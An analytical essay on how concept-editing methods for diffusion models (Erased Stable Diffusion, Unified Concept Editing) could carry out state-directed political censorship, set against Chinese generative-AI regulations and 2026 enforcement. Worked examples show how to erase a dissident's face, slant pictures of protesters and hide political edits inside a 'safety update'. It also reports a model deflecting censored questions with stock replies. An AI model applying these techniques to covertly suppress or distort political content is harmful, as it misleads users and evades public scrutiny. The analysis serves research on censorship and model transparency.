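# Concept editing as a tool for state-directed political censorship of generative models

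## What concept editing is and where a model can be censored

Concept editing is a family of techniques for changing a trained AI model so that it produces a chosen person, event, object or style differently, or stops producing it. The editor alters the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, without retraining the model from scratch. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, used it to remove artists' styles from an image model, reduce nudity and correct stereotyped pictures of professions. Researchers call it concept erasure when the aim is to stop the model from producing the concept at all. The same techniques work on political targets. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, a paper on a newer erasure method, removed the former German chancellor Angela Merkel from an image model as one of their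 test cases, and they warn that others could use the same capability to "enforce ideological censorship".

Suppose a regulator tells a company that its image model must no longer depict a particular dissident. Most people use the model through the company's website, but it is also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The company could delete the dissident's photographs from the training data and train a new model. It could edit the existing model's weights, or train the model further so that it declines requests to depict the dissident. It could also leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it, or withdraw the service.

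Whether governments could use concept editing for political censorship depends on whether an edit can censor a model, whether government rules give companies a reason to choose editing over the alternatives, and whether anyone is doing it. Each question needs its own answer, because researchers can remove a politician from a model in an afternoon even if no regulator has asked for it and no company has released the result.

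### How a prompt becomes a picture or a sentence

A generative model is a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. *Z-Image* (2025), an open-weight image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about six billion. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file has the model. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that starts from these weights and uses far fewer examples. Companies use it to turn a raw model into a product, but anyone with the file and enough computing power can do it.

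Text-to-image diffusion models learn to predict random noise that has been added to captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, subtracts the noise the model predicts, and repeats this until an image is left. The prompt influences every step. A text encoder turns its words into lists of numbers, which in Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most early erasure research, affect the picture through cross-attention. Cross-attention computes a query for each region of the half-formed image, and a key and a value for each word. The better a word's key matches a region's query, the more that word's value contributes to the region. Much of the link between a name and a face therefore depends on the cross-attention weights, which is why many editing methods change those weights.

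The system also exaggerates the prompt's effect. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, with the prompt (*c*) and without it (∅), and the system combines the two predictions:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + α · [ε(*c*) − ε(∅)], with α greater than 1.

The term in brackets is what the prompt contributes. If the prompt contains the dissident's name, this term pushes each step towards the dissident's face, and α multiplies the push. Newer image models use the prompt differently. Z-Image, for example, joins the words and the patches of the image into one sequence and processes them together. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) points out that most older erasure methods do not carry over directly to models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, because these models lack a separate cross-attention stage.

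Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the system picks one. The prompt steers the output by changing these probabilities. The information a model uses to write about a dissident is spread across its weights, not stored in a record that someone could look up and delete. Unlike a diffusion model, which on its own can only return an image, a language model can refuse a request in words.

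### Five places to act

The options open to the company in the example compare roughly as follows.

| Where the company acts | Cost | Who can see it | Reversal | Does a downloaded copy carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Little before training; a whole new training run afterwards | Whoever holds the dataset | Fine-tuning on new pictures of the person | Yes |
| Weights (concept editing) | Seconds to minutes on one processor | The company; outsiders only by testing | The company keeps the original; others can try to retrain the concept | Yes |
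| Further training (refusal) | A fine-tuning run | Users, if the model declines openly | More fine-tuning | Yes |
| Filters on prompts and outputs | Small, but due on every request | Users see a block, not the list behind it | Immediate | No, or only until the user removes the filter |
| Withdrawal of the service | Lost users and income | Everyone | Relaunch | No |

None of these measures reaches a copy that somebody downloaded before the order came. "Carries" refers to copies that people download afterwards.

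**Training data.** The makers of Stable Diffusion tried to remove sexual content by filtering the training data. For version 2.0 they filtered a dataset of five billion images and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor, the chip on which these models run). Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran 4,703 test prompts through both versions. The old version produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the filtered one still produced 417. One person is a much narrower target than nudity, so the dissident might well be easier to filter out, and the tools have improved. Z-Image's developers built a search system that traces a faulty output to the cluster of training images behind it, so that they can prune the cluster. Indexing a billion items takes about eight hours on eight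 processors, or some $130 at the rental price they assume. Their captioning program also includes the names of public figures and known events in the captions. They built these tools to improve image quality, but the same search would find a dissident's photographs.

Cleaning the training data before training costs a company only a search of the data, but doing it afterwards means paying to train the model again. Z-Image's training run took 314,000 GPU-hours, or about $628,000, which its developers present as unusually cheap. A company that had to comply with an order within a month would be unlikely to retrain, though it might clean the data for its next model.

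Grebe and colleagues timed edits to the weights of FLUX, an open-weight image model. Unified Concept Editing, a method from 2023, removed Angela Merkel in 12 seconds, and their own method took 1 minute 23 seconds. An automated classifier recognised Merkel in all 100 images before the edit and in none of 100 after it, with either method. The edits also made other politicians harder to recognise. Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama had been recognisable every time, but the average fell to 73 per cent with the older method and 75 per cent with the newer one.

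Users get no notice of this kind of edit. Unified Concept Editing, a method from Gandikota and colleagues, maps an unwanted name to a harmless substitute, such as a painter's name to "art". If the dissident's name were mapped to "man", the model would produce a competent portrait of a generic man, and a user who had never seen the dissident would have no reason to suspect an edit. A journalist with an unedited copy could find the difference by running the same prompt through both versions, but not if the model only ever existed in edited form.

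**Further training.** Refusal training also changes the weights, often with the same tools, since many erasure methods are forms of fine-tuning. Erasure is meant to leave the model unable to depict the dissident, whereas refusal training teaches it to decline or deflect, and it may still hold the answer. Because this behaviour is stored in the weights, it remains when someone else runs the model. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight language model, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, outside the developer's own service, using 10,030 prompts that had already drawn censored answers from its sister model, R1. DeepSeek-V3 refused outright only 48 times, but 1,296 times it gave a stock reply that was favourable to China and did not answer the question. Deflection is much harder for a user to recognise than refusal, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns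 that firms which build products on such weights can pass the restrictions on to customers who are unaware of them.

Others can undo this kind of training, at least in part. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, which reduced its political refusals while preserving its reasoning ability. Other researchers have used editing to remove censorship, by locating the weights most associated with it and deleting them.

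**Filters.** A filter is a separate program that blocks prompts or outputs without changing the model's weights. The crudest filters match keywords. *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* (Yu, early 2024) describes Chinese services that force the user to restart the conversation when a sensitive word appears in the question or the answer. Commercial image services now use AI models for the same job. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one check before a request reaches the image model, another on the input text and images, and a last one on the finished image. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to break its rules. In the "Political" category, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of its two new models, produced an acceptable image in 90.4 per cent of attempts, the filters blocked 9.2 per cent, and 0.35 per cent got through.

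Filters suit a regulator whose list changes often, because the operator can add a name within minutes without affecting the model's images of other politicians. However, users who download the model can disable them. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter that was easy to switch off because the code was public; Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues cite a 2022 tutorial advertised as removing it in five seconds. Users can also disable methods that steer the image away from a concept while the model is running. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, count these methods as concept erasure, but for censorship they belong with filters because they leave the weights unchanged.

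**Withdrawal.** A company can also switch off the function or leave the market. In early 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from creating images of people a few days after launch because the results were historically absurd. It did so without a government order. In China, the state can force a service to close. The internet regulator may fine or shut down companies that do not comply, and the country began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Withdrawal stops a service from drawing a dissident, but everyone notices because it also removes everything else the service could draw.

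For a company that only runs a website, then, a filter does nearly everything the regulator asked for, and an edit adds little except damage to other faces. But once other people have the weights, they can run the model without the filter. Retraining is slow and expensive, whereas an edit is inexpensive, inconspicuous and present in every new copy. If concept editing is used for political censorship in the future, open-weight models are the most likely place. They are also the easiest models for outsiders to inspect. With a closed model, an outsider who sees that the dissident is missing cannot tell whether the weights or a filter is the cause, a limit that *Six misconceptions about large language models* also notes.

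### When the missing face is the state's doing

State-directed censorship is the suppression of political content when a government requires it by law, licence or pressure, whoever carries it out. The definition includes private companies because governments rarely modify the models themselves. Pan and Xu define censorship in almost the same way, as government-mandated restrictions that regulation compels companies to implement. They quote the Chinese regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, which describes one company dropping questionable data sources and others refining their filters. Both measures count as state-directed, although engineers at private firms carried them out.

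Companies also block images of political figures without a state requiring it. Midjourney, a US image service, stopped users from making pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 election, according to PBS's *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (2024). OpenAI once restricted images of public figures in general and in 2025 switched to letting them opt out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

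Midjourney's ban on images of Chinese president Xi Jinping is harder to classify. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) describes Xi as the only world leader whose likeness the service then refused. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said "We just want to minimize drama" and argued that political satire could endanger users in China. Nobody has produced an order from Beijing. Under the definition above, the ban is the company's own choice, made out of fear of what a state might do to its users. It would count as state-directed if evidence emerged of a demand or a threat to the company.

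A model may also fail to draw the dissident because its training data contained few pictures of that person. If a government has spent years removing someone's photographs from the national web, a developer who gathers data there in good faith will find few to collect. Slanted text enters training data the same way. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a widely available training dataset matched state-scripted news or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Chinese state-media source. When they trained an open-weight model further on state-scripted news, its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more favourable. In these cases the state influences a model without any official asking a developer to change it.

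Separating these causes requires comparisons. Pan and Xu put the same questions to Chinese and foreign models in both Chinese and English, reasoning that gaps in Chinese training data should show up mainly in Chinese. They also asked about less sensitive Chinese topics, where a model that is weak or built for different customers should also do badly. They concluded that differences in data and markets could not explain the whole gap between the two groups of models, but cautioned that an observational study cannot prove that regulation caused it. An equivalent test for the dissident would ask the model to draw people who are about as widely photographed but whom no regulator has banned. If the model draws them well and fails only on the dissident, thin training data is a poor explanation, but showing that the company acted on an order would still require a document or a witness.

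## What Chinese rules require of generative models

Published rules in China require companies that offer generative models to the public to keep several kinds of political content out of the models' output. A 2023 regulation bans the content, and a national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how a company can show that it complies. Neither text names a dissident, but because these duties already apply, an official does not have to write to a company about a particular one. A company has no reason to edit its model to meet a duty that a filter can satisfy, so the duties that matter for concept editing are those that apply to the model's weights.

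### The Interim Measures and the filing system

Seven Chinese central government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The list of banned content also includes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information".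 The Measures define only three terms, none of which is in this list.

Under Article 9, a provider carries the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, so it can hardly blame the user who wrote the prompt for a forbidden picture. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, report it to the authorities, and correct the problem through "measures such as model optimization training". A filter could stop and remove the content, but optimization training changes the model's weights. The words "such as" allow other remedies.

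The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative models without offering them to the public. A laboratory may therefore keep an uncensored model for its own research, and a company may keep the original weights of a model that it releases only in censored form. The Measures are less clear on whether publishing weights counts as providing a service. The definition of a provider includes anyone who offers a service through programmable interfaces "and other means", and no article deals with open-weight release.

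Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and complete a filing procedure before they operate normally in the market. In practice, a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative service with the provincial office, according to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). An application that merely calls a model somebody else has filed needs only a local registration.

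By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Cui (2025) reported in the state newspaper China Daily that the number of filed services was 64 in December 2023 and 302 a year later. It reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registered applications run on filed models, so whatever a developer has done to its model to pass the assessment also affects products that other companies build on it.

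Inspectors can ask a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and the provider must give them technical help. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the authorities can suspend the service. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice would mean blocking it.

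### What the national standard asks companies to count

The Measures do not specify how clean a model has to be. The figures are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services (the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security"). It builds on TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. The "T" in "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended, but its introduction lists filing, testing and evaluation as its uses, so a company that hopes to file has good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security all helped draft the standard.

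Appendix A lists 31 types of risk. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values and closely follow Article 4 of the Measures. Three of these are plainly political: inciting subversion of state power and the overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; and inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. The other five are terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. The rest of the list covers nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two problems with accuracy and reliability in sensitive fields such as medicine.

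The appendix mentions no person, event or symbol. Providers have to collect keywords, write test questions and draw up criteria for recognising each listed risk themselves. The standard does not require them to publish these materials. A company therefore makes the first judgement about whether a portrait of a dissident harms the national image. No public text defines that phrase, so two companies could read it differently.

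Before collecting training data from a source, such as a web domain, data supplier or open dataset, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. For example, if 6 per cent of the articles sampled from a news site break the rules, the provider may not collect any of the site's articles, including the harmless ones. The provider must repeat the check after collection, with the same limit. Providers may use foreign data, which here includes data from Hong Kong and Taiwan, but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard doesn't specify a ratio.

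All the remaining data must then go through a filter. To check the result, an assessor examines at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the whole collection, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must be acceptable. These rules make banned subjects rarer in the data, but a company that follows them exactly could still train a model that draws them. In a collection of a billion images, 2 per cent is 20 million, far more than a model needs to learn a face.

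Appendix B describes the lists and question banks that a provider should prepare for the safety assessment.

| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | What it must cover | Minimum update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | The 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination, with at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
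| Questions for testing output | 2,000 | All 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each of those 17 and 20 for each of the others | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks, with at least 20 questions each | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Subjects such as China's political system, history, beliefs and heroic martyrs, with at least 20 questions each | Monthly |

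The weekly update is easier to make with filters than by changing the model, because clause 5.4 calls for a new internal safety assessment after every important model update.

### Which duties reach the weights

Under clause 5.2, the standard's main requirement for a finished model, at least 90 per cent of "model-generated content" must be free of all 31 risks. A note to clause 5.1 defines that phrase as original content that comes directly from the model, without other processing. A filter therefore cannot help a company pass, because it acts after the model has produced its answer.

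Appendix B uses the same phrase for the test itself. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions from the bank to the model and judge the answers by hand. They also run a test of at least 1,000 questions in which software judges the answers, and the model must score at least 90 per cent on both. For copyright risks, the appendix instead sends assessors to the service interface, where any filters would be active. This difference suggests that the drafters did mean raw output. However, the appendix doesn't tell assessors to switch the filters off or explain how they would obtain unfiltered answers. A company that ran the test through its ordinary website would be measuring the model and its filters together, so in practice the tests may not assess the weights themselves, although the standard's wording covers them.

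A model could also meet the 90 per cent threshold while failing every question on the three plainly political risks. At the minimum sizes, these risks account for 150 of the 2,000 questions, or 7.5 per cent, so a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 75 such questions. A model that failed only those would score about 92.5 per cent. Companies may well write more political questions than the minimum, and a regulator may insist on it, but the overall rate alone would not require companies to remove political content from their models.

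The refusal test is harder to pass. Under clause 5.2, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others. Assessors ask the model at least 300 questions from each of two banks, one of questions it should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. In a refusal bank of the minimum size, 500 questions, at least 60 (12 per cent) cover the three political risks, so a model that answered all of these could be expected to fail even if it refused everything else.

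For a language model, these limits favour trained refusal over erasure. If an edit completely removed an event from the model, the model would probably give a wrong or confused answer about it instead of refusing. The bank of questions that the model should answer also covers China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model silent or ignorant about Chinese politics in general. The model has to discuss the permitted parts of a subject and decline the forbidden ones, so it must be able to tell them apart. Clause 5.2 also calls for technical measures to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception", which further training can do but deletion cannot.

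The standard's methods fit this reading. Clause 5.1 makes the safety of raw output one of the main measures of quality during training. Its example methods are optimizing the model with the test questions and "safety fine-tuning" on human-labelled examples, and assessors check the training records for evidence of such work. Clause 5.3 requires providers to deal with problems after launch through targeted instruction fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training that rewards preferred answers) "and other methods". The named methods all change the model's weights, as does the optimization training in the Measures. *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes political requirements as increasingly part of the design and operation of AI systems. These clauses support that description, though the methods they name are ordinary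 further training.

Machine unlearning, a group of methods meant to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model, is mentioned only once in the standard. Clause 5.1 lists it with fine-tuning as a remedy for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on a certain input. The Measures and the standard do not mention concept editing or prescribe unlearning for political content, but they do not forbid either method. The phrase "other methods" is broad enough to include an edit, and if an edit made the raw output cleaner, that would count towards the 90 per cent.

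### Image models and models on phones

Nearly all of these duties apply to images. Providers have to filter image data, assessors sample at least 4,000 training images where a model uses them, and the question banks must cover every kind of output the service offers. The thresholds are the same as for text, and none of the political risks is specific to images. One item outside the political group, "unauthorized use of the likeness of another", matters a great deal for portraits. A company could block a dissident's face on that ground without making any political judgement, and the same ground would cover portraits of officials and film stars.

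The case for concept editing is stronger for image models than for text models. A diffusion model cannot decline in words, so a company that has to improve its raw output can only clean the training data or change the weights. If a test question asked for a banned flag, a model edited to draw a plain red cloth instead would produce an acceptable picture, which would count towards the 90 per cent. Whether it would also count as a refusal is uncertain, because the standard does not define refusal for a model that can only draw. Editing can also damage other faces, as in the Merkel test by Grebe and colleagues. If it damaged the faces of China's heroic martyrs, the company could lose marks, because the assessment includes questions about them. This is an inference from the text of the rules, and no company is on record as having reasoned this way.

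A filter on a company's server can't check the output of a model that runs on a phone or laptop, so clause 6.7 of the Standardization Administration of China's standard requires the provider to install a security module on the device. The module must review output with a keyword library, keep logs, and fetch new keywords whenever the device is online. Three of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 run on phones.

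That solution works for a manufacturer that controls the software on the device, but users of an open-weight model can leave the module out. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, and has no separate requirements for published weights. Even so, a company that uses the same weights for its website and for public download would pass on any changes it had made to meet the raw-output test. Foreign users would then download a model altered for a Chinese filing procedure that does not apply to them.

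### Enforcement in 2026

On 30 April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists disinformation, harm to minors and distorted versions of classic literature among the targets. Officials would also examine whether large models had completed filing, how their operators reviewed content, and whether their training data was safe.

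In the first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, cleared over six million pieces of content and had nine open-source datasets taken down, Xinhua reports in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). In response, according to the report, Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and digital fingerprint matching. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, built a separate model to review text and images, including conversations in which a user's intention changes over several turns. DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies while it collects and prepares data. These measures act on filters or training data, and the report gives no example of a company changing a finished model to remove a subject.

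In the second phase, officials removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists seven kinds of case, including fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities, disturbing cartoons for children, and chatbots with sexual content. None is expressly about political content. The political rules may still have an effect, because the regulator chooses which cases to publicise, and a company that blocks a forbidden answer in advance leaves no violation to punish.

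According to the same report, Douyin, Weibo, Tencent and others enlarged the databases of faces, voices and known violations that their detection systems use. The report presents this as a defence against impersonation and other abuse, but a platform could also use such a database to block pictures of a dissident, whichever model made them. The operators of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four of the main chatbots, tightened their review of training text and their limits on output. Those limits might include changes to the models' weights as well as filters, but the report doesn't give enough detail to tell.

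Before new rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba removed the custom agents that users had created on Doubao and Qwen (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Those rules concern AI companions, but the episode shows that large companies will give up a popular feature when making it comply looks too difficult.

It is harder to know how thoroughly companies carry out the testing. In a note on its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's standard, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm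 SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 models, nine of which had a result published at or before launch. This is weak evidence of non-compliance, because companies may have tested privately, the standard calls for records that an assessor can inspect but does not require publication, and many of the models came out before the standard took effect.

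Other reporting suggests that companies take the political part seriously. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, describes rules that require chatbots to learn from politically filtered data and pass an ideological test before release. Woo's Wall Street Journal article, *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, reports that specialised agencies now help companies pass. (In the standard, 2,000 is the minimum size of the question bank, and an assessor may use as few as 1,000 of the questions.) A market for this help implies that companies see failure as a real risk. It also means that a good score may partly reflect coaching, since the clause on training encourages companies to optimize their models with similar test questions.

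### Political rules for models elsewhere

Other governments have also set political conditions for generative models, but with less reach. In the United States, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these contract terms can lose the sale and have to pay for removing the model, but it can still offer the same model to everyone else. A company might still change its model's weights to win a federal contract and then sell the changed model to the public. India came closer to requiring a licence in March 2024, when its IT ministry advised platforms that their AI models should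 not threaten the integrity of elections and told them to seek permission before releasing under-tested models. The ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. Unlike China, neither country requires public chatbots in general to pass a test of political content before release.

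## How an edit removes a person, event or symbol from an image model

A company that wants better raw output from a finished image model has to change the model's weights. In 2023 researchers published two ways to do this for a named concept, and later papers still build on them or compare results with them. Erased Stable Diffusion briefly trains the model further to steer it away from the concept. Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, calculates new weights directly. Both need only the concept's name, so an editor can remove a dissident from the model without having a photograph of that person.

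### Training a model to steer away from a name

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and colleagues start from a statement of what the edited model should do. It should produce an image less often the more strongly the original model connects that image with the unwanted concept:

P_new(*x*) ∝ P_old(*x*) / P_old(*c* | *x*)^η

Here *x* is an image, *c* is the concept, P_old(*c* | *x*) is the probability, according to the original model, that the image shows the concept, and η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the concept is the dissident, and the original model was equally likely to produce a portrait of him with P_old(*c* | *x*) = 0.9 and a portrait of a stranger with P_old(*c* | *x*) = 0.01. With η = 1, the edited model should produce the stranger's portrait 90 times as often as the dissident's.

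A diffusion model does not calculate probabilities for whole images. It predicts noise, so the formula has to become a rule about noise. Bayes' rule and a standard link between noise predictions and probabilities give this target for the edited model:

ε_new(*x_t*, *c*) ← ε_old(*x_t*) − η · [ε_old(*x_t*, *c*) − ε_old(*x_t*)]

*x_t* is a half-finished picture, and the term in brackets is what the name adds to the prediction. The guidance formula that image generators use to exaggerate a prompt's effect adds this same term, but here it is subtracted.

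Suppose that at one point in the picture the original model predicts noise of 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the dissident's name, so the name adds 0.3. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so after successful training the name adds −0.3. If guidance multiplies this contribution by 7.5, the combined prediction changes from 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45 to 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05. The step then pushes the picture away from the dissident's face instead of bringing it out.

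Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model under edit produces a half-finished picture, with the dissident's name as the prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once without it.
3. The program combines the two predictions into the target above.
4. It adjusts the edited model's weights so that its own prediction for the name moves towards the target.

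Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with one picture in each. The editor doesn't need to collect data, because the training material comes from what the original model has already learned about the face.

The editor also has to choose which weights to train. Training only the cross-attention weights, through which the words of the prompt act on the picture, produces an edit that mostly takes effect when someone types the concept's name. Training the other weights produces an edit that also affects pictures whose prompts never mention the concept. Gandikota and colleagues recommend the first method for artists' styles and the second for nudity. For political targets, the first would suit a named person, while the second would suit a flag that might appear in the background of any street scene, or an event that users can describe without naming, such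 as a man standing in front of a column of tanks.

The results varied with the target. For artists, 13 people looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. Genuine works averaged 3.85, images from the original model 3.21, and images from the edited model 1.12. On the nudity test, the edited model produced 134 images with exposed body parts, about a third as many as the version retrained on filtered data.

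Ten kinds of object were harder to remove. An image classifier recognised the object in 78.2 per cent of pictures before the edit and in 12.6 per cent after it, but for churches the figure only fell from 73.8 to 54.2 per cent. The edit had mainly removed the crosses and left the buildings. This was a failure if the aim was to remove an ordinary church, but it would have been close to the desired result for someone who wanted to remove religious symbols from pictures of buildings.

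### Calculating the new weights directly

UCE needs no training rounds. It changes two kinds of matrix in the model's cross-attention layers. A text encoder first turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding *c*. Each matrix *W* then produces an output *Wc*, which is a key for one kind of matrix and a value for the other. The editor lists the concepts to change, *E*, and the concepts to preserve, *P*, and chooses a target output *v\** for each concept in *E*. To erase a painter, Gandikota and colleagues set *v\** to the old matrix's output for the word "art".

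The new matrix should send each unwanted concept to its target and each preserved concept to its old output. UCE finds the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

min over *W* of Σ_{i∈E} ‖*W c_i* − *v_i\**‖² + Σ_{j∈P} ‖*W c_j* − *W*_old *c_j*‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a line through points. Setting its derivative to zero and solving for *W* gives the answer in one step:

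*W* = (Σ_{i∈E} *v_i\* c_i*ᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} *W*_old *c_j c_j*ᵀ) (Σ_{i∈E} *c_i c_i*ᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} *c_j c_j*ᵀ)⁻¹

The program repeats the calculation for the key and value matrices. The edit takes less than a minute, even when it covers several concepts.

An example with two numbers per word shows what happens. Let the old matrix be the identity, which returns whatever goes in. The dissident's name has the embedding (1, 0), and "person" has (0, 1). The editor wants the name to give the output for "person", so *v\** = (0, 1), and puts "person" on the preserve list. The first bracket of the formula is then

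[0 0; 1 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [0 0; 1 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The second bracket is the identity, so its inverse changes nothing. The new matrix therefore has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Word | Embedding | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dissident's name | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "Person" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A fellow activist, on neither list | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

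The edit does exactly what the editor asked for the first two words, but it also changes the activist's embedding, which lies between the other two. The first number, which made the activist distinctive, falls to zero, and the second rises from 0.8 to 1.4. The editor didn't choose to change the activist's embedding, which moved because it overlaps with the name's.

Adding the activist to the preserve list halves the damage to the activist's output but partly undoes the removal of the dissident. The formula then gives a matrix with the rows (0.18, 0.24) and (0.82, 0.76). The activist's output becomes (0.3, 1.1), the dissident's name now gives (0.18, 0.82), and "person" shifts to (0.24, 0.76). This matrix can meet only two of the three constraints exactly, so the formula spreads the error across all three. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so their matrices can meet far more constraints,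 but long lists of names use up that capacity.

The calculation is the same whatever the words mean. To reduce nudity, Gandikota and colleagues set *c* to the embedding of "nudity" and *v\** to the output for an empty prompt. To erase a painter, they used the painter's name and "art". To erase a dissident, an editor would run the same code with the dissident's name and "person".

The same formula can also change how a subject looks without removing it. To correct stereotyped pictures of a profession, the program sets the target to the profession's own output plus adjustable amounts of attributes such as "male" and "female". It then generates sample pictures, measures the proportions and adjusts the amounts until the proportions are close to the desired ones. Before editing, only 6 per cent of the model's pictures of a "CEO" showed women. Someone could replace "CEO" with "protester" and "female"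 with "violent", and the model would still draw protests but make them look more dangerous. Gandikota and colleagues did not try anything like this, but it would be the visual counterpart of soft censorship, in which a model gives an answer but slants it.

Researchers have combined edits for artists, professions and nudity in a single model. A company could therefore include a few political names in an edit that it announces as a safety update. The published file would contain one set of changed matrices, with no label to show which name caused which change.

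The UCE paper's nearest evidence on symbols comes from the same ten kinds of object. With no preserve list, the edits cut recognition of the target from 78.2 to 2.6 per cent on average, and from 73.8 to 8.4 per cent for churches. Gandikota and colleagues mention removing harmful symbols as a possible use, but whoever makes the edit decides which symbols are harmful.

### A hundred faces in five seconds

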